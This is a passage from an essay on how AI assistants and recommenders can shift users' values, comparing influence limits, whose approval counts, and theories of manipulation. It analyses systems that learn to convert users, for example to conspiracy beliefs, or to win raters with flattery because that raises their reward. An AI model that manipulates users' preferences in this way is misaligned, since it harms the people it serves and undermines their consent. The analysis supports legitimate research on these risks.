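| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped create, but slightly below zero when judged by the users' original preferences. The penalty reversed this result. It also cut engagement by about 30%, which the researchers describe as a slight loss, though a company that sells advertising might disagree.

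Those figures depend on perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained and scored the recommenders with their learned model instead, the penalised version still ranked higher, but the model scored the unpenalised one at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A designer who released anything scoring above 7 would have released it. The model's error was much smaller for the safer, penalised recommender, which it scored at 15.15 against a true 15.52.

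Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people are more complicated than their simulated users, and that they designed the simulation so that changing users would increase engagement. The penalty also sets no hard limit, so a recommender can still shift someone a long way if the extra engagement outweighs it.

### A speed limit and a total limit

Kanwal and Tran do propose hard limits. Under their "bounded influence" rule, designers compare the assistant's policy, π, with a baseline policy, π₀, by measuring the gap between the average cognitive states the two would produce at each time t:

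Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀).

Here d is some measure of distance, and θ covers only preferences, because Kanwal and Tran track beliefs separately. The rule then sets two caps:

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

They describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change. But the formula caps how far a person may be from her baseline at any moment, so she could reach that distance in a single week. A speed limit would cap how much the gap grows from one week to the next, Δ(t) − Δ(t−1).

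The difference matters for Nora. Suppose that without the assistant, friends would have kept their 2-point lead all year, and that the ratings version shifts the balance towards work by 0.08 points a week for 50 weeks. Suppose also that the speed limit is 0.1 points a week and the total, B, is 50.

| Week | Growth in gap that week | Gap from baseline | Running total of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
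| 10 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 4.4 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 26.0 |
| 34 | 0.08 | 2.72 | 47.6 |
| 35 | 0.08 | 2.80 | 50.4 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 4.00 | 102.0 |

The assistant stays within the speed limit every week but exceeds the total limit in week 35. By the end of the year it has used twice its allowance, and work leads by 2. The assistant would have met Kanwal and Tran's original cap, with δ_max at 3 points, until week 38. An assistant that moved her 2.9 points in one week would also have met that cap.

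A limit on total change is also more practical, because nobody could measure a shift of 0.08 points in a week. If Nora's answers to a questionnaire vary by half a point depending on how she slept, that variation would hide the weekly change but not a change of 4 points over a year.

The running total, though, depends on how long a change lasts as well as how large it is, because it adds up the gap for every week. If an assistant helped Nora get over a fear of public speaking in January, and this permanently moved her 1 point from her baseline, the total would reach 50 by the end of the year with no further influence. If it helped her in November instead, the total would be about 8. A cap on the gap at the end of the year would treat the two cases alike, which seems more sensible for a change she keeps because she likes it.

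Averages can also hide change. If an assistant moved half its users 4 points towards work and the other half 4 points towards friends, the average would stay the same and Δ would be zero. The definition in the 2024 paper would count this as a change, because the spread of outcomes is different. It would also count the effect of the weather forecast. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the baseline and both limits for others to choose, so whether a given year breaks their rule depends mostly on those choices.

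### When no single week makes the difference

In the table, Nora's friends and her work are tied in week 25, and work leads by 0.08 points in week 26. The assistant did nothing that week that it hadn't done in week 3, but anyone watching only her ranking would say she changed in week 26.

Philosophers call this difficulty the heap paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and a single extra grain can't make the difference, so two grains don't make a heap, and neither do three. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap.

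A developer could defend the assistant in the same way, but something in the argument must be wrong, because it would prove both that the assistant can never modify anyone and that it always does. If the assistant hadn't modified Nora after one week, and one more week of 0.08 points can't turn an unmodified person into a modified one, then it hadn't modified her after 50. In reverse, if 50 weeks modified her, then 49 did, and so on down to a single morning's plan.

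Philosophers disagree about where the developer's argument fails. Some think words like "heap" have an exact boundary that nobody can discover. On that view, one particular week made the difference, and Nora will never know which. Supervaluationists think such words have many acceptable boundaries, and that a claim is true if it holds on all of them. It is then true that some week made the difference, but not true of any particular week that it did. Both views reject the premise the argument needs, that one more week never matters. A total limit picks one boundary for practical purposes, as a voting age does, and the choice can be reasonable even though nobody matures overnight at eighteen.

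Nora's situation is closer to an example the encyclopedia quotes from Dorothy Edgington, in which a dieter doesn't care at all about the difference one chocolate will make to her weight. If the assistant had asked Nora every Friday whether she minded that week's change, she could honestly have said no 50 times, and nobody would have asked her about the 4 points. A developer who compares each new version of an assistant only with the one before can miss the total change in the same way. If every version moves users slightly further than the last, each can pass, because the baseline has moved with them.

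### Drifting, converting and going back

Small steps are also easy for the person taking them to overlook. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described three ways in which people make the changes that shape their lives, and she returned to them in *Big Decisions* (2006). Someone who opts knows that she faces a real choice and that it will transform her irreversibly. Someone who converts also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels compelled, and typically comes to see her old life as wrong. Someone who drifts knows that she is making decisions but doesn't see that any of them is big. She can tell only afterwards that a series of small steps settled the matter. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include careers, marriages, lives of crime and drug addiction.

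Drifting in this sense depends on what a person notices, whatever caused the change, so Nora drifted in both the habit version and the ratings version. She chose how to spend each day without ever deciding how to spend her thirties.

A speed limit would therefore flag conversions and miss drifting, which may be the wrong way round. A convert's friends can see that she has changed and argue with her about it, and she can at least say what she has given up. A drifter has no particular moment at which to object. Ullmann-Margalit thought that a drifter may be deceiving herself when she sees only small choices where an informed observer would see a momentous one. With an assistant, there is a less damning explanation, which is that Nora sees one morning's plan at a time, while the company may have a year of her conversations on its servers.

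But slow change isn't always worse. Ullmann-Margalit recommended small steps as a reasonable way to approach a transforming decision. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic with an offer from abroad can teach there for a term before moving the family. These steps can be as small as Nora's, and they protect people because each leaves a way back. Taking on one more evening of work would protect Nora in the same way if she could still go back to her old arrangement when she wanted to.

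Whether a change can be undone may matter more than its size. Suppose Nora and a colleague each stop using the assistant for three months. The colleague had moved 4 points from her baseline and returns to it within weeks. Nora had moved only 1 point, but her friends have stopped inviting her, so she stays where she is. A limit based on size would treat the colleague's case as more serious. Part of what keeps Nora from going back is her friends' behavior, which a measure of her cognitive state would miss.

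The other obstacle is that a change can remove the wish to reverse it. *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become the "boring type" his friends had turned into as parents. He had a child, became boring and was happy. Carroll and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which a developer regularly relearns Bob's preferences to avoid holding him to old ones, but once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he asks for more of them.

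Reversibility matters because everyone involved may be wrong about whether a change is good, and a reversible change lets them correct the mistake. A designer who can't tell good changes from bad ones therefore has more reason to limit irreversible changes than large ones. Permanence alone doesn't make a change bad, since learning to read is permanent and people don't want it undone.

### Hard cases for the baseline

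Every measure so far depends on how the person would have changed otherwise, which isn't obvious for a chat assistant. Doing nothing could mean that Nora gets no reply, uses a search engine, or asks her sister. If her sister is ambitious and would have moved her 3 points towards work, the assistant's 4-point shift leaves a gap of only 1 point. Carroll and colleagues had the same problem in one of their 2024 examples, a feed that could show news or clickbait. They treated news as the inactive option and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

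Suppose a man is becoming addicted to gambling. He wants to gamble one night a week in January and, without an assistant, would want to gamble four nights a week by December. One assistant helps him stay at one night, while another encourages him until he wants to gamble every night. Both leave him three nights from the four-night baseline, so a limit on distance from that baseline treats them identically. An assistant that said nothing as he went from one night to four would score perfectly, because he would end up at the baseline.

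Using his January preferences as the baseline would give the right answer here, but the wrong one for someone outgrowing a prejudice. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparison with no intervention fails when a person's existing course includes serious harm, and they name addiction, discrimination and violence. Deciding that the harm is gambling four nights a week, rather than the assistant's interference, takes a judgement about what is good for him or what he would want on reflection, which can't be made by measuring how far his preferences are from a baseline.

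An eight-year-old who uses an assistant for her homework has no settled preferences to protect, and it would be absurd to judge her at sixteen by what she wanted at eight. Without the assistant, parents, teachers and television would still influence what she came to like. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the assistant with a human tutor.

That is a better baseline, but tutors differ. One good tutor might leave her liking mathematics at 2 on a ten-point scale and another at 8. An assistant that leaves her at 8 matches the second tutor, yet its average distance from the two is 3. Carroll and colleagues propose averaging when there are several trusted courses, which here would penalise an assistant for doing what a good teacher does. Measuring the distance to the nearest acceptable tutor would avoid this. Someone would still have to decide which tutors are acceptable, and parents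 who disagree about religion or discipline would draw up different lists.

If everyone Nora knows uses the same assistant, she can't find her baseline by giving it up, because it would still influence her through other people. Her manager would still use it to plan the team's week, and her friends would still repeat its opinions. Suppose the assistant has moved its users 4 points towards work, and spending time with them moves a non-user 3 points in the same direction. Comparing users with people who quit would then show an influence of 1 point instead of 4.

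Studies of social media have a similar limitation. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised experiment before the 2018 US election in which losing access to Facebook reduced people's political polarisation and raised their reported well-being. Most of the participants' friends presumably stayed on the site, so the experiment measured the effect of leaving Facebook while others still used it. This may be quite different from Facebook's effect on the country as a whole.

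Limits for each person can also miss changes across a population. If an assistant moves each of a million people half a point in the same direction, each may be well within the limit while the population grows noticeably more alike. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence of this kind from creative work, where generative AI improved individual results but reduced their collective variety. They argue that when people's preferences develop together, the process can't be governed one user at a time. The 2024 paper suggests treating θ as the combined preferences of a whole group. But the group needs a baseline too, and the society of ten years ago is a poor one because much else has changed since.

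Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. A developer could also compare two versions of an assistant, which doesn't require a society untouched by it. The developer could give one version to some towns and a differently trained version to others, assigning whole towns so that neighbours with different versions don't affect each other. If people in the towns whose version was trained on users' approval ended the year 2 points closer to work than people in the other towns, the experiment would show that the developer's choice of training had moved them 2 points, but not where they would have been without an assistant.

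## Whose approval counts: the earlier self or the later one

However far an assistant has moved Nora from her baseline, she may be glad of it. People who get over a phobia or fall in love end up a long way from where they would otherwise have been, and few of them want to go back. So it seems natural to let Nora decide whether the assistant wronged her. The argument for doing so has three premises:

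1. What Nora values is up to her, so a change in her values wrongs her only if she didn't consent to it.
2. She consents to a change if she endorses it on reflection, knowing what changed and what caused it.
3. On reflection, Nora endorses the change.

If all three premises are true, nobody has wronged Nora. But premise 3 doesn't specify whether it means the earlier or the later Nora. In the ratings version of her year, she would have been dismayed in January to hear what was coming, but by December she is pleased with it. The change she is judging also shaped her December opinion, so her approval isn't fully independent.

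Premise 2 also has a problem, because it treats approval after the fact as consent. A surgeon who operates on a sleeping patient without asking doesn't get her permission when she wakes up and thanks him. Her thanks may show that she would have agreed beforehand, but Nora's approval doesn't show even that, since she would have refused in January.

### Alice's diet and Bob's feed

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food, so whatever the assistant does will go against something she told it.

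In the first version of the story, Alice may have changed her mind on her own. In a second version, the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned to soothe her worries about her health because that satisfied her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She keeps eating badly and ends up truly satisfied. The later Alice endorses what happened, though the earlier Alice might have been horrified by it.

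The case of Bob, the sceptic whom a feed could turn into a believer in conspiracy theories, illustrates the disagreement with numbers. As before, he scores conspiracy content −100 and its absence 10 while he is a sceptic. Once he believes, he scores the content 100 and its absence −100. Suppose the feed shows him the content three times in a row. He is still a sceptic for the first showing and a believer for the other two.

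| Whose scores count | Conspiracy content three times | No conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 30 |

Scoring each moment by how Bob rates it at the time sounds fair. It favours converting him, but only because there are three steps. Over two steps, showing him the content would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20. A system that plans further ahead has more reason to convert him, because it counts more of the moments he enjoys as a believer against the one he dislikes as a sceptic.

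A score of −100 for the first showing may be too mild if Bob dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist. But Carroll and colleagues point out that if the sceptic lowered it, the believer could raise his own scores in response, and the two could go on like this forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which nobody knows how to check.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

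The paper compares eight objectives, or rules for what a system should maximise when its user can change. They differ mainly in which version of the user does the scoring.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Best policy towards a sceptical Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | Convert him, given three or more steps |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | Convert him, even with only one step |
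| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been at each step without the system | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how he changes | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Bob as he is now, for the next step only | Leave him alone |
| Privileged | One version of Bob that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice |
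| Unambiguously desirable | Every version of Bob that could exist, each with a veto | Leave him alone |

The real-time and final objectives are the most permissive, and Carroll and colleagues think common training methods resemble them. A recommender that maximises clicks over time resembles the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Chatbot training that relies on human ratings is closer to the final objective, because the rater judges a reply after reading it. Anything in the reply that wins the rater over counts in its favour, including flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission. The case for the final objective is that people judge better in hindsight, which is often true when nobody has manipulated their later judgment.

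Judging by the initial self protects Bob from being turned into a believer if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to try to convert him back if he ever stops believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that a system holds a person to one set of evaluations that he might otherwise have abandoned. They also give the example of a therapy chatbot that a developer trains on a patient's preferences at the start of treatment. If the patient approves of his unhealthy habits of thought then, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later.

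An assistant that optimizes the initial objective can also change people. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. His assistant could push him into it, but once he is a poet he will hate the life. Judged by his initial ambition, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though as a poet he will score every step at −10.

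The natural-shifts objective leads to the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition and continued to score poetry highly. It also rules out helping people grow beyond what they would have become alone. The myopic objective counts only the next step, so it gives the assistant no reason to change Bob for later reward. But it favours clickbait, which pleases people now and loses their trust later, and it favours showing Bob more conspiracies if he already believes them.

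If one self's approval counts more than the others', the result depends on which self the designer picks. The designer might pick the person as he would be if he knew more and thought more clearly, an idea the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Nobody can ask that version of Bob, so the designer has to guess his answer, and a designer who believed in the conspiracies would guess differently from one who didn't.

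Unless the privileged self happens to be chosen well, only the constrained and the unambiguously desirable objectives leave both Bob and Derek alone. The constrained objective bans influence, which usually leaves a system nothing to do. The unambiguously desirable objective, which the researchers propose, is slightly less restrictive. It allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about scores it at least as highly as inaction. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that no other can improve on for one version without being worse for another. Converting Bob fails this test because the sceptic's score would fall from 30 to −300. Nudging Diana, the tired woman on the couch, into exercise also fails.

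This objective gives every self a veto, but in one example it still allows influence. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one short of his target. An assistant could make him more anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. The objective permits this, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

Diana's scores match Bob's, so no single objective can give priority both to Bob's preferences as a sceptic and to Diana's preferences once she has energy. Yet it may well be right to defer to the earlier self in his case and the later self in hers. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model omits information that might distinguish the cases, and that a fuller description could include it. But someone would first have to know what to include, which the consent test was meant to settle. They are still cautiously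 optimistic, because people find acceptable ways to help friends and relatives who are changing, without any theory of which self to obey.

### Being glad afterwards

Policymakers face the same problem with nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, held that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) calls people's own judgments a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge improves their welfare, and acknowledges that this test raises questions about when to ask them.

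Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines someone who would rather stay childless. The government nudges him into adopting, he bonds with the child, and he becomes glad of the nudge. If his later judgment is the only one that counts, the nudge was legitimate, even though the government steered him towards a life he didn't want, knowing that he would come to want it.

In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, that risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had waited, because waiting would have given her a different child. Her gladness will be sincere, but it is a poor reason to conceive now.

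Deborah would have been glad to have either child. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that the standard may give no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever choice they made. Nora could be in the same position. If she would have been just as pleased in December with a year that deepened her friendships, her approval of the year she had is no reason to prefer it.

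Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences describes one way people come to approve of what they have. Elster began from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A person's preferences are adaptive in this sense if they have narrowed to fit her options without her intending it. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want something else, as an injured runner might take up swimming and work at liking it.

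In the habit version of Nora's year, her friends gradually stopped inviting her out, and by December she no longer wanted invitations. She might sincerely say she prefers it this way, but she would probably say so whichever friends had dropped her. Restoring the option would be a reasonable check. If her friends start calling again and she still prefers to work, the missing invitations no longer explain her preference. The check wouldn't help with the ratings version, where she had plenty of invitations all year and turned them down.

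### Binding the later self

The earlier self at least made up her mind before the assistant began to influence her. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, considers how much authority an earlier decision has. In his story, a young Russian nobleman plans to give away his land and makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan. Parfit asks what she owes him once he is middle-aged and cynical and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

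Parfit compares the Russian's wife to the friend of a smoker who has said, "never give me cigarettes, even if I beg". The friend needs no unusual theory of personal identity to justify refusing, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment, whereas the Russian is thinking clearly. Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him, so the Russian seems able to release his wife. Parfit suggests that she may still feel bound if she believes that the young man she made the promise to has in a sense ceased to exist and so can no longer release her.

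Alice's assistant could be in either position. If she wants fast food at eleven at night after a bad day and will regret it by morning, her original instruction works like the smoker's. If she has decided, after months of thought, that she would rather enjoy her food than live longer, she is more like the Russian. An assistant that still refused her would be enforcing the wishes of an earlier self who no longer exists.

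Readers tend to side with the wife, but this may be because they sympathize with the peasants. Suppose instead that a young landowner despises peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them anything, however soft-hearted he becomes. In middle age he grows kinder and asks her to release him. Few people would want her to refuse. This promise has the same form, and the young man cared about it just as much, so the young socialist's authority can't come from being the earlier self.

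The earlier self may also lack the knowledge to decide. L. A. Paul (2020), in *Whose Preferences?*, describes transformative experiences, which teach a person something she couldn't have imagined beforehand and change what she cares about. Her examples include becoming a parent, fighting in a war and converting to a religion. According to *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Paul thinks this combination makes the problem doubly serious, because the chooser doesn't know how she would value the outcome and the experience may change how she values it.

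Paul applies this to a patient with dementia, Mrs. Black. While well, she prefers not to receive life-prolonging treatment if she can no longer recognise her friends and family. Later she no longer recognises them, but she is content and prefers to receive it. Paul argues that no higher-order preference resolves the conflict, and that there is no fact about what Mrs. Black wants apart from what she wanted then and what she wants now. Her family therefore can't simply treat the earlier document as a guide to her present wishes.

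Most changes an assistant might cause are much milder than dementia. Nora in December still remembers January and can explain why she once thought as she did, so she can compare her two outlooks in a way that Mrs. Black can't. Her December judgment may deserve more weight the better she can still make that comparison. If she can only describe her January self as lazy or naive, she has probably lost some of what she needs to compare the two fairly.

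### Asking both

Pettigrew also rejects the compromise of requiring approval from both selves, at least in its simple form. This rule would protect the childless man, who objects beforehand, and Bob, but it would also allow some bad changes. In one case, a woman wants a child slightly more than she wants to stay childless. If she has one, she will find her life much worse, but she will still think it better than life without the child. She approves before and after, yet she would have been far better off with the slight regret of never having had one.

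Pettigrew instead proposes a weighted average. Each self scores each possible life, and the chooser decides how much weight to give each self's scores. She owes every self some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, but she may favour the selves she identifies with. In his example, the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self gets one quarter.

| | Present self's score for parenthood | Later parent's score for parenthood | Weighted score for parenthood | Score for staying childless |
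|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers childlessness, would become a happy parent | 8 | 128 | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 | 12 |
| Prefers parenthood, would become an unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 | 120 |

A nudge passes if the weighted scores favour it both before and after the nudge. This test now protects the unhappy parent, since 99 is less than 120. But it still allows the government to nudge the childless man into adopting, which made the original standard look wrong. With these scores, parenthood scores higher whenever his future self's weight is above one thirtieth, because the score of 128 outweighs the others.

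The same thing could happen to Bob. With the sceptic weighted at three quarters and the believer at one quarter, the conspiracy feed scores ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50, below the 10 he gives a feed without conspiracy content. But suppose a better-designed feed could make him a fanatic who scored it at 500. The average would then be 50, which is above 10, so the feed would pass. A test that counts the later self's enthusiasm favours whoever can produce the most of it. Bob could block this feed by calling the fanatic's values abhorrent, but a feed that turned him into a fanatical golfer would still pass, because he wouldn't find a golfer's values abhorrent.

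Pettigrew also considers people who have never decided how much weight to give their future selves, which surely includes most users of an assistant. He thinks it would be wrong for a government to decide this for them by nudging, because of the power it has, and suggests that the same may be true of any actor with great power over a person's life. On that reasoning, the same change in Nora could be acceptable from a friend and unacceptable from a company whose assistant talks to a large part of the population. Pettigrew doesn't think a loss of autonomy explains the wrong. On a common view, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims and the way those aims formed, and the nudged parent endorses both.

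### Growing on purpose

Sometimes the earlier self wants to change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. His friend Gail seems to get the balance right, and he expects his preferences to gradually come to match hers if he spends more time with her. If he does so and his preferences change as he expects, neither his earlier nor his later self has much reason to object.

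Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people like this. Someone who takes a music class to learn to love classical music doesn't yet love it, so she can't fully explain what makes it worth loving. She has a dim idea of its value and works towards seeing it properly. On Callard's account, the student is learning a value rather than gambling on becoming a different person, and her later self will understand what her earlier self was after.

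The later self's approval counts for more when the earlier self aspired to the change, because the later self is completing something the earlier self began. Aspiration also explains why an assistant can change a person a great deal without wronging her. If Nora had said in January that she wanted to take her work more seriously and had asked for help, a year of encouragement would have been what she asked for. But in all three versions of her year, she asked only for advice.

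The line isn't sharp, though. An assistant could also suggest the aspiration, perhaps by mentioning to a user one week that people with her talents often regret not aiming higher. She then says she wants to aim higher, and the assistant helps her. To tell whether the aspiration was hers, one would have to look at what she wanted before the suggestion and how hard she worked on it herself. Giang, for example, had been dissatisfied with his seriousness before anyone offered to change it.

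### Fifty small agreements

Nobody could reasonably ask Nora in January to approve a whole year of changes in advance. Asking her every Friday to approve that week's 0.08-point change would be easier, and by the end of the year she would have moved 4 points, with 50 honest approvals on record.

Nora's approval of each weekly shift may not add up to consent to the whole change. Suppose that at any given time she would accept a shift of up to 0.1 points but refuse a proposal to move her more than 1 point from her current position. She accepts a shift of 0.08 points each Friday. After 12 weeks she has moved 0.96 points, and after 13 weeks 1.04, which is more than she would have agreed to in January. Nobody overruled her, and she never contradicted herself, because she judged each shift from her position at the time rather than from where she started.

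Each week from January to December, Nora accepts the person she will be a week later, but the Nora of January doesn't accept the Nora of December. Approval is in this way like what Parfit calls connectedness, which, unlike continuity, can hold from each week to the next without holding across the whole year. So when Nora agrees to fifty weekly changes, she hasn't agreed to the year's change. For her to do that, someone would have to describe the total change to her while she could still refuse it, for instance by showing her every few months what she wrote in January beside what she says now.

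People often go through large changes in small steps without anyone describing the overall change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* uses love as its example. Smiling at a new acquaintance, having coffee with them and later having dinner are not transformative individually, but someone looking back over decades together may find that she could never have imagined the bond she now has. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) likewise argues that many transformative experiences build up over long periods.

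Few people think a husband has wronged his wife because she never consented to the total effect of their marriage on her. If he hasn't, premise 1 is too strong, because a person can have no complaint against whoever caused a large change in her values even if she never consented to it. The missing consent matters more when the other party could foresee the total change and she couldn't. A developer that had measured how a year of use changes people could foresee it, unlike a man on a second date with his future wife.

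### Asking how one may be changed

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin propose, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, that a system should find out what people want to happen to their preferences, rather than ask them whether they approve of who they have become. They distinguish three kinds of these meta-preferences.

A person can like or dislike a preference she already has. A film she enjoys but wishes she didn't is a guilty pleasure, and one she is happy to enjoy is what the two researchers call a "righteous pleasure". She can also have a preference about what she will want in future. One of the researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to start liking them. And she can have a preference about what causes a change, as Nora does if she objects to becoming ambitious through flattery.

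If a recommender could predict the effects of its recommendations, it could ask permission before making one that would shift a user's preferences. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they see it. They also suggest that a system show users what it has inferred about them. If it infers from a week of odd viewing that someone loves 1970s musicals, she can correct it, and the system can treat that week as an anomaly.

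This improves on the eight objectives, which cannot directly represent a person's wishes about how they change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that limitation and suggest letting a person's scores cover the change from one set of preferences to another. This might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even if their scores for the content itself were the same, because Bob could object to becoming a believer through selected videos while Diana could welcome nudges out of her fatigue.

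Alice already has a meta-preference of this kind, since she told the assistant which of her future wishes to ignore. But her instruction was crude, and she could have said instead, "Hold me to this when I'm tired or upset, but let me change my mind if I've thought about it for a week." That would cover both the late-night craving and the considered decision, and the assistant wouldn't have to choose between her earlier and later selves.

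Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that an assistant can influence meta-preferences too. A recommender could first change what a user wants to happen to her preferences and then change those preferences with her permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may alter what someone wants for lunch without altering her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may alter that wish too. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

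*Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) adds that a person's higher-order preferences may differ before and after a transformative experience, just as her ordinary ones do. Appealing to her preferences about those higher-order preferences wouldn't help, because they could differ too.

A partial answer is to require that permission come before the influence it permits. Suppose Nora says in January that she is willing to be changed by evidence but not by flattery. By December, after a year of warm replies, she says that she doesn't mind flattery. If flattery led her to that view, her new permission can't justify it, and January's rule still applies. If she got there by reading about how encouragement helps people persist, she changed the rule in a way the rule allowed. Constitutions that specify how they may be amended work in the same way.

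A rule of this sort gives the earlier self some authority without reward lock-in, because it restricts how Nora may change but still lets her become ambitious, religious or fond of jazz. Following a person's starting rule can still trap them if the rule is bad. A member of a sect might say that only his leader's teaching may change him and that outsiders' evidence may not, and an assistant that respected this would help keep him in the sect. Anyone who wants to make an exception for him has to explain what is wrong with his rule, and can't do that by appealing to what he approves of, either now or later.

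### Consent to a risk of changing

Some medical treatments may alter what patients care about. In psychedelic therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin under supervision, usually to relieve a condition such as depression. The therapy may also change her outlook or values, and a clinician can tell her so beforehand. She can consent to that risk even though, for the reasons Paul gives, she can't know what it would be like to see the world differently. Similarly, someone can agree to an operation that may leave her with chronic pain without knowing how the pain would feel.

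That is weaker than consent to the result, but still worth having. The patient learns before the treatment that her values may change. The treatment takes place on known dates, so she can postpone it, bring a friend or write down beforehand what matters to her. Afterwards, she and the people close to her know when to look for a change and what may have caused it. Her later approval also counts for something, especially if depression distorted her judgment before the treatment.

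Nora had none of this. She opened the assistant to plan a Tuesday, and no single session was the one that might change her. A warning that "this product may influence your values" would hardly have helped, because the same is true of newspapers and relatives. A useful disclosure would have to be specific, for example that people who used the assistant daily for a year came to rank work higher relative to friendship than similar people who didn't, and by how much. The developer could disclose this only if it had measured the effect. Nora could then have decided in January whether to take the risk, and when she noticed in March that dinners bored her, she would have had some idea why.

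## Persuasion and manipulation: does the route of the change decide?

When Nora said in January that evidence might change her but flattery might not, she was setting a rule about how she could be changed, and leaving open where she might end up. Many people would apply her rule to everyone. On this view, the route view, a change in someone's preferences or values is their own if it came through their capacity to weigh reasons. If it bypassed that capacity, somebody or something did it to them. The size of the change doesn't matter. Turning a lifelong meat-eater into a vegan does him no wrong if it's done through arguments he could have rejected, but tricking him into liking one brand of soup slightly more does wrong him.

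On the route view, we don't need a baseline or have to choose between the Nora of January and the Nora of December, because we judge what happened between them. The evidence version of her year passes easily. Judging the ratings version requires an account of what it means to bypass someone's judgment, and philosophers have offered several, which differ on even ordinary cases.

### Nagging, guilt trips and cake

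*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert in the paper's sense if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Someone who knows that another person is trying to sway her can take that into account when she decides. If she doesn't know, she carries out the other person's plan and thinks it is her own. This can happen even when the result is good. Suppose a man admits he drinks too much, and his friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He cuts down for what he thinks are his own reasons, and he would probably feel manipulated if he found out.

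Much manipulation is obvious, which is a problem for this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people can hardly fail to notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are standard examples. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and gives in to a bad reason. But a mother might guilt-trip her daughter by telling her not to worry, she'll be fine alone at Christmas. The daughter knows what her mother is doing and could refuse to visit, but she goes. Saying that she merely acted on a bad reason leaves out that her mother chose that reason because it would hurt.

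Cass Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the degree that it fails to engage a person's powers of reflection sufficiently, whether or not it is hidden. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might say that 90% of patients survive it, knowing that fewer would agree on hearing that 10% die. But some influences hardly engage reflection and yet seem harmless. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new, and a candidate who wears a suit to an interview gives the panel almost no evidence of what he is usually like. "Sufficiently" could be read loosely enough to exclude these cases, but then every verdict would depend on how that word is read. It is also hard to explain on this definition why Iago is manipulative, since he engages Othello's reflection a great deal by supplying a few clues and letting him reason his own way to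 murder.

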